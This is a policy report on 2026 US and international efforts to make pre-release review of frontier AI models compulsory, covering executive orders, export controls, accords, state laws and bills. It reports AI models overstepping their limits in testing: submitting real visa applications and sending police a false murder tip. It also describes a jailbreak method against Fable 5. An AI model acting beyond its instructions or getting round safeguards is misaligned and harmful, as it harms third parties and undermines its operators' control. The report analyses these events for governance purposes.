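By 21 May the White House had a voluntary version of the order ready for signature. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how officials cancelled the Oval Office ceremony with about three hours' notice, when some of the five AI company heads invited were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

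Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 political allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

The abandoned draft would have given the government and selected partners access to a model for up to 90 days before its public release. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff for this and cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at any time if every developer allowed the full 90 days, or about two with a 30-day window.

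### What the June order asks of developers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, gives instructions only to the government. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

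The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

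The 30 days of government access mentioned in the order come before release to trusted partners, but press reports, including a Tom's Hardware headline, often described them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gives a model to officials on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government will have had it three months before the public, even though the developer used only the 30 days in the order.

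Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described the change from 90 days to 30 as a lighter approach and quoted Politico calling it a victory for the industry. The concession was probably smaller than the 60-day difference, because the draft's 90 days ended at public release and the order's 30 days end earlier.

Section 3(c) addresses the fear of licensing by stating that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeated the point. But the disclaimer covers only what section 3 itself authorizes. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including export control, so section 3(c) does not promise developers that the government will not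 stop a release.

The order also lacks a safe harbour. It promises developers that submit models "appropriate" confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, but section 5 rules out any right enforceable in court. Submitting a model also does not protect it from later action, whereas a CFIUS clearance generally does protect a takeover.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had more experience of such tests than any other civilian agency. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were in charge, though they had to consult CAISI's parent, NIST. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission. A plausible explanation is that the order focuses on cyber abilities and involves classified tests, both of which suit the NSA better than a standards institute.

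### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, along with a less restricted model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 used the same underlying technology as Mythos 5, with safeguards against misuse, including for hacking. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the agencies designed their framework. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that American officials, the British government's AI institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

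Three days later, on 12 June, the White House telephoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and demanded that it disable both models within about an hour and a half, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The trade publication Capacity reports that the government tried and failed to persuade the company to pause voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive under export control law in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

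The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. This included foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's statement. Americans could still legally use the models, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, which gave the order the effect of a recall.

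The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* traces the warnings to Amazon and other companies. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood the method to amount to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

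Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (published by iTnews), reported that the government's emphasis was different and included the risk of foreign military use. If officials feared that a foreign intelligence service would use the models, the minor flaws in one demonstration would have reassured them less than they reassured Anthropic. The public evidence does not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was, and much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

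Anthropic complied, but objected that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said it supported giving officials the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the directive. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Capacity reported that these were about 100 approved companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He reserved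 the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

The letter did not mention Fable 5. The next day Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that several agencies thought the model could safely return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA "still have to give Fable 5 the green light". The June order has the NSA set a threshold for a voluntary review, but in this case the agency apparently had a say in whether a commercial product could go back on sale.

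The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company agreed in exchange to tell officials about malicious activity, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models. Voluntary programmes usually involve similar commitments, but Anthropic accepted these while a binding order was keeping its best product off the market, and Lutnick could reinstate the licence requirement.

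### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day as Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. The company had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it made the change because officials asked it to. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government to reach general availability quickly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

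OpenAI received no known order, and the June executive order gave officials no power to issue one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes a request to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI could legally have refused and released the model to everyone.

Refusing a request for limited release looked riskier after 12 June. Suppose twelve days of limited release would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost it $300 million. The developer does better to agree if refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than about 17 percentage points. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and receive a binding order within hours, so it had good reason to expect a much larger increase.

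### Whether review became de facto mandatory

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events created a licensing system even though no law established one. In its view, no single measure would amount to licensing, but together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. The export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's limited release showed that the threat worked.

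The think tank accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that the president now has this power without rules or automatic court review. It notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation. It also imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published rules would not prevent it.

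The administration replies that it neither approves nor disapproves releases. This is legally correct, because no statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. It is harder to reconcile with the June negotiations. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to foreign nationals until Lutnick removed the licence requirement, which is approval in the ordinary sense. The reply is more defensible for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to wait.

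The argument that the programme is compulsory in practice is stronger for the timing of releases than for review itself. Anthropic had given government testers access to its model, and the government acted after the launch because of a warning from other companies. No public case shows what happens to a developer that refuses to submit a model at all. In two cases, officials asked a leading developer to hold a model back. One company refused and received an order, and the other agreed. Two cases within a month are not many, but other developers had little more evidence to judge by.

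Frazier and Rozenshtein had described this risk in Lawfare on 26 May, before these events. They thought that if the order were abandoned, the government would get access through "back channels, on terms set case by case". When a serious threat arrived, a White House without an orderly process would improvise, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Trump then signed an order, but the process it promised did not exist when the warning about Fable 5 came in. Sacks had feared that the voluntary framework would turn into licensing, but the compulsion came from a power that the Commerce Department would have had without any framework.

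### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished their framework in early August, roughly when the order required, but the White House did not publish it. One reason to keep the threshold secret is that an exact description of the tests could reveal to a foreign government what American officials can detect and what they fear. It is less clear why the White House should also withhold the terms for developers, including how they submit a model, how officials protect it and what happens if the two sides disagree. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for this information.

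Secrecy probably harms smaller firms more than the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were in constant contact with officials over the summer and could ask what the framework meant. A start-up has to approach the government to learn whether its model is above the threshold, which means starting the voluntary process before it knows whether the process applies to it.

The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem for firms that only use AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that it would let officials pick winners and losers, and that companies left outside the group might be less prepared for new attacks. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the government's role in selecting partners could allow weaponization. The White House had said in June that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Without a published list of partners or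 criteria, a rejected firm cannot check whether that is true.

### The accord of 29 September

In September attention moved from how attackers could use new models to what the models did on their own. A hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models had caused alarm, and several developers were calling for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

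Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and staff with enough authority to act on the results. They also promised independent outside assessments and a committee of independent board members to review each company's progress. The accord included no dates.

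Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The 2023 commitments were a first step towards binding rules, whereas Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he did plan a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

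Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and its own board reads the findings. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways because it relies on self-regulation. They disagree mainly about whether developers can be trusted to carry it out. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign the accord.

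### The statement of 9 October

In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to lead the government's work on AI. It is named after the term "super intelligence", or SI, which he had recently told agencies to use for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

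Within days Anthropic brought it a problem the company had discovered in late September. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

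The task force responded on 9 October with a statement that Axios printed in full. It told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. The task force called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", and said late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

Axios reported the task force's demand to all AI companies as a mandate, and noted that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary "at least in name". But the statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order that would create a legal obligation. It mentions only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord signed ten days earlier. The main points of that accord, as Duball reports them, do not include reporting incidents to the government, and the accord could not in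 any case bind companies that had not signed it.

Unlike NHTSA's crash-reporting order of 2021, the statement also sets no penalty, does not define an incident and gives no deadline more exact than "immediately". Officials could still use other powers to put pressure on an AI developer that failed to report an incident, as Anthropic knew well, but that is different from a duty that a court would enforce.

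The reporting process that was "not optional" did not yet exist. At its first formal meeting, the task force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The next day, 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on the same subject, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The ninth is "Notify Government", and the agencies describe all ten as voluntary.

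The guidance provides a definition that the task force had left out, covering cases in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set. The visa applications would probably qualify, though a company could argue about whether 20 unprocessed forms were significant. Within one week, a developer could read in one official document that reporting was compulsory and in another that it was recommended. The second is closer to the law, at least at federal level, because guidance of this kind cannot create a legal duty and the task force had not identified one.

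### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the signatories of the September accord and agreed on dates. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI as a signatory. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

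By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as Anthropic's had done. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance with the accord.

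The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary and unenforceable, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. Stan also points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract.

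## Proposals and laws that would make AI review compulsory

The six companies that agreed in December to hire outside auditors can still break that promise without a legal penalty. Three American states have passed laws that make some earlier promises legally binding, and the European Union has gone further. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing of models before release, which none of the three state laws requires.

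The measures differ mainly in what a developer must hand over and who judges it. A duty to publish a safety plan makes a company explain how it tests for and limits dangerous abilities, but the company writes the plan itself. Incident reporting gives officials the facts about a failure after it happens. An outside audit is done by an independent auditor, who may check only whether the company followed its own plan. Government testing has officials examine the model itself, and a power to block release lets them act on what they find.

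### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

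Leading developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to a model's abilities, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Many also issued system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. SB 53 made both kinds of document compulsory. Its requirement on model weights was newer, since most of the companies that signed the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protected their weights.

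*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind this design. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials can check the claims. But a company with a vague or modest framework has little to breach.

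Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the definitions in California and New York generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted by mistake hurt nobody, so California's reporting duty probably did not apply to them.

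New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated a version without the ban that is much closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

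Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day and, unlike the other two, requires annual independent audits. The requirement applies to large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers had used outside testers before, but usually for particular models and on terms they negotiated themselves. The companies that signed the September accord should have auditors about a year before Illinois requires them.

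### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

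The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, but a company that stays out of the code has to show its compliance by other means. The Commission has said it may ask such companies for more information, so signing offers a company a modest benefit.

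The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

European officials do not have to approve a model before its release, but their power to evaluate one resembles the call-in power of CFIUS.

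| | Published safety plan | Incident reports | Outside audit or evaluation | Government testing before release | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Required | Within 15 days | Not required | Not required | None |
| New York | Required from 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required | Not required | None |
| Illinois | Required from 2027 | Required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not required | None |
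| European Union | Sent to the AI Office under the code | Required | Often required under the code | Not required, but officials can evaluate a model | Can restrict or recall a model |

### Britain's promised bill

Britain has less law on frontier AI than the EU or California, but probably more experience of testing it. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Developers voluntarily give it access to models, sometimes before release. It was one of the testers that tried to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model launched in June 2026.

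In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in weaker terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The leading developers have kept working with the institute, so the delay has done it little visible harm, but they could withdraw without breaking the law.

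### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day that AI executives signed the accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass a bill that would require government access to models. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

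The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have had to adopt safety plans, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

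Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His objection to haste had some merit, because Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number.

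One senator therefore stopped a mandatory review bill that day, but only from passing without a vote. Warner said he would keep pushing it. Cruz told the Senate that he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

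### Three proposals in December

By 4 December Congress had three more detailed proposals before it. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had negotiated for months. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support the draft. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the draft's core provisions as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

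The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It placed developers in higher tiers based on how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The tier determined how thorough the outside review would be. According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, a "large" developer would need a third party to certify only that it complied with its chosen framework, while a licensed verification organization would judge whether a "very large" developer's safety practices were adequate. FAI adds that the commerce secretary would have an emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

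Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the two newer proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
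| Who tests or checks models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs for release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Approval | Testing and compliance with government standards |
| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that kept a model off the market until the regulator approved it. Under an emergency power like the one in July's FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless officials intervened. The difference matters most if the regulator is slow or short of staff, because delay keeps safe models off the market under MONITOR and lets dangerous ones onto it under FRONTIER.

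Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Evaluators would examine models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Its most unusual clause would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

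Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the duties on developers would begin around July 2028. Until then, testing of new models would still depend largely on the voluntary programme.

### Whether federal law would replace state law

Supporters of federal regulation have disagreed about state laws as much as about the testing rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for a national framework, and the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states still kept passing AI laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure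 AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

Developers have a reasonable argument for a single rule. A company operating in California and New York already faces two deadlines for reporting an incident, and other states could add different definitions and audits. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters backed the July bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". But a company can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, so the burden so far is small. It would grow if states imposed conflicting technical requirements.

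Opponents of an override fear that Congress would replace state duties with something weaker. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate on 16 September for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. That power was the strongest instrument on safety groups' list, but to get it they would have lost the state laws they already had.

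None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy saying it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. Leaving stronger state laws in place removes the objection that divided food safety groups from manufacturers over the FRESH Act. It also removes the main benefit a federal law could offer developers, and Cruz has said federal standards must address the patchwork of state laws.

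### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Some developers are asking for legislation. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

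Blocking only public release would not address the risk that Amodei's waiting period is meant to reduce, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before selling it. A dangerous model could therefore help design its successor before it is released. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring testing before internal use.

David Sacks, whose phone call helped stop the White House order in May, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. A large developer can afford evaluators and auditors, but a smaller rival may not. Officials who depend on the leading companies for expertise may also adopt those companies' view of what is safe.

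The suspicion is fair, because established firms have often supported mandates that burden their competitors. British pesticide manufacturers wanted a law that would stop cheap imports, and large American cosmetics companies backed rules they mostly met already. Anthropic also has its own reason to want a statute with a defined procedure, since two of its models were withdrawn under an export control letter that gave few reasons. But the waiting period would most disadvantage the companies with the strongest models, since it would give everyone else time to catch up. Thresholds based on spending, like those in July's FRONTIER Act, can also spare small firms. Whether Amodei's plan would entrench the leaders depends on details such as who pays for testing and how quickly a newcomer reaches the threshold.

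### The case for keeping review voluntary

One can argue for voluntary review without fully trusting developers. AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, and a statute that specifies tests may require the wrong ones within a year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related argument for compulsory transparency over prescriptive rules. Voluntary testing already gives officials things that no state law requires, including models with their safeguards removed. Companies that feared a penalty for every bad result might share only what the law required and send lawyers to meetings with officials.

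Officials could also abuse a power to license models. The administration used export controls against Anthropic while the two were in a separate legal dispute, and a statute could give future officials an easier way to favour some companies over others. The independent judges Cruz wants would partly address this concern, as would published criteria and a right of appeal, both of which the administration's present methods lack.

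Voluntary testing is weak because a developer can stop co-operating when testing becomes most expensive to it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put restraint ahead of their share price. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require them everywhere. Voluntary testing also leaves officials with no agreed response to a bad result. In June they had to choose between making a non-binding request and using an export control law that Congress had not designed for the purpose.

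### Prospects in Congress

None of the three proposals is likely to become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire. None of the bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. After the White House meeting that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

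The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who wants legislation on catastrophic risks as well as other harms. Democrats will control Congress from January, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help proposals whose sponsors are almost all Democrats. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that passed.

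The proposals therefore need Republican votes, and a few may be available. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory for models above a computing threshold. Hawley argued for mandatory testing again in the Washington Post on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Even the accord that Trump signed that day says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, although he has shown no sign of wanting to do so soon.

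## What legislation did and what agencies did on their own

Until Congress passes an AI bill, federal agencies can only use the powers they already have or ask developers to co-operate. Agencies in the earlier cases were often in the same position. Some reviews became compulsory through a new statute, and others through an order or rule under existing authority. In other cases, officials pressed firms to comply without a clear power to make them, or nobody acted.

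| Route | Examples | Speed | Scope | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | British medicines and pesticides, some foreign investment, American cosmetics | Nine months for FIRRMA, more than 20 years for pesticides | Whatever the legislature chooses, including penalties and exemptions | Another statute, or a sunset clause |
| Existing authority | Pipelines, vehicle crash reports, nanomaterials, export controls on Anthropic's models | Hours to eight years | Only what the older law covers | A new order, non-renewal or a new rulemaking |
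| Pressure without clear authority | The limited release of GPT-5.6, the AI incident statement of October 2026 | Days | Only firms that fear the consequences of refusing | Officials stop asking, or firms stop complying |
| Inaction | Engineered plants, British nanomaterials | – | Whatever arrangement already exists | A later decision to act |

Legislatures sometimes move faster than agencies. FIRRMA, the 2018 law on foreign investment, took nine months from introduction to enactment, while the EPA's nanomaterials rule took eight years. TSA could issue its first pipeline directive in 19 days only because Congress had given it an emergency procedure.

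A rule made through the slower procedure is harder to drop. The nanomaterials rule survived the change of administration in 2017, but Biden's AI reporting requirement, which was based on an executive order, ended on his successor's first day in office.

A statute can also offer firms more in return than an agency rule can. Congress freed cosmetics companies from some state rules and exempted some investors from review. The FDA's proposed rule on food ingredients, by contrast, would leave state laws in place.

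*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law review article, explains that agencies often do nothing about a new technology because they need a good deal of evidence to justify a rule. They wait while the technology's effects are uncertain, and by the time the evidence arrives, the industry has enough political influence to resist regulation. The article proposes letting agencies impose temporary moratoria while they organize experiments on the risks.

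Inaction can also end a programme, if its legal authority has a sunset clause.

### Chemical plants: a compulsory programme that expired

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. Sites that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report to the department, which then decided whether they were high-risk. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, about 3,200 sites were high-risk by 2023, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals.

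Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on subjects such as fences, access to sensitive areas and computer security. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, approved the plans. It was supposed to inspect each site every two years and could order corrections. Sites also had to have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see.

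Congress had extended the programme's legal authority four times, once just a day before it expired, HSToday reported. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The next day Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the extension by unanimous consent, the procedure that later failed for Warner's AI bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

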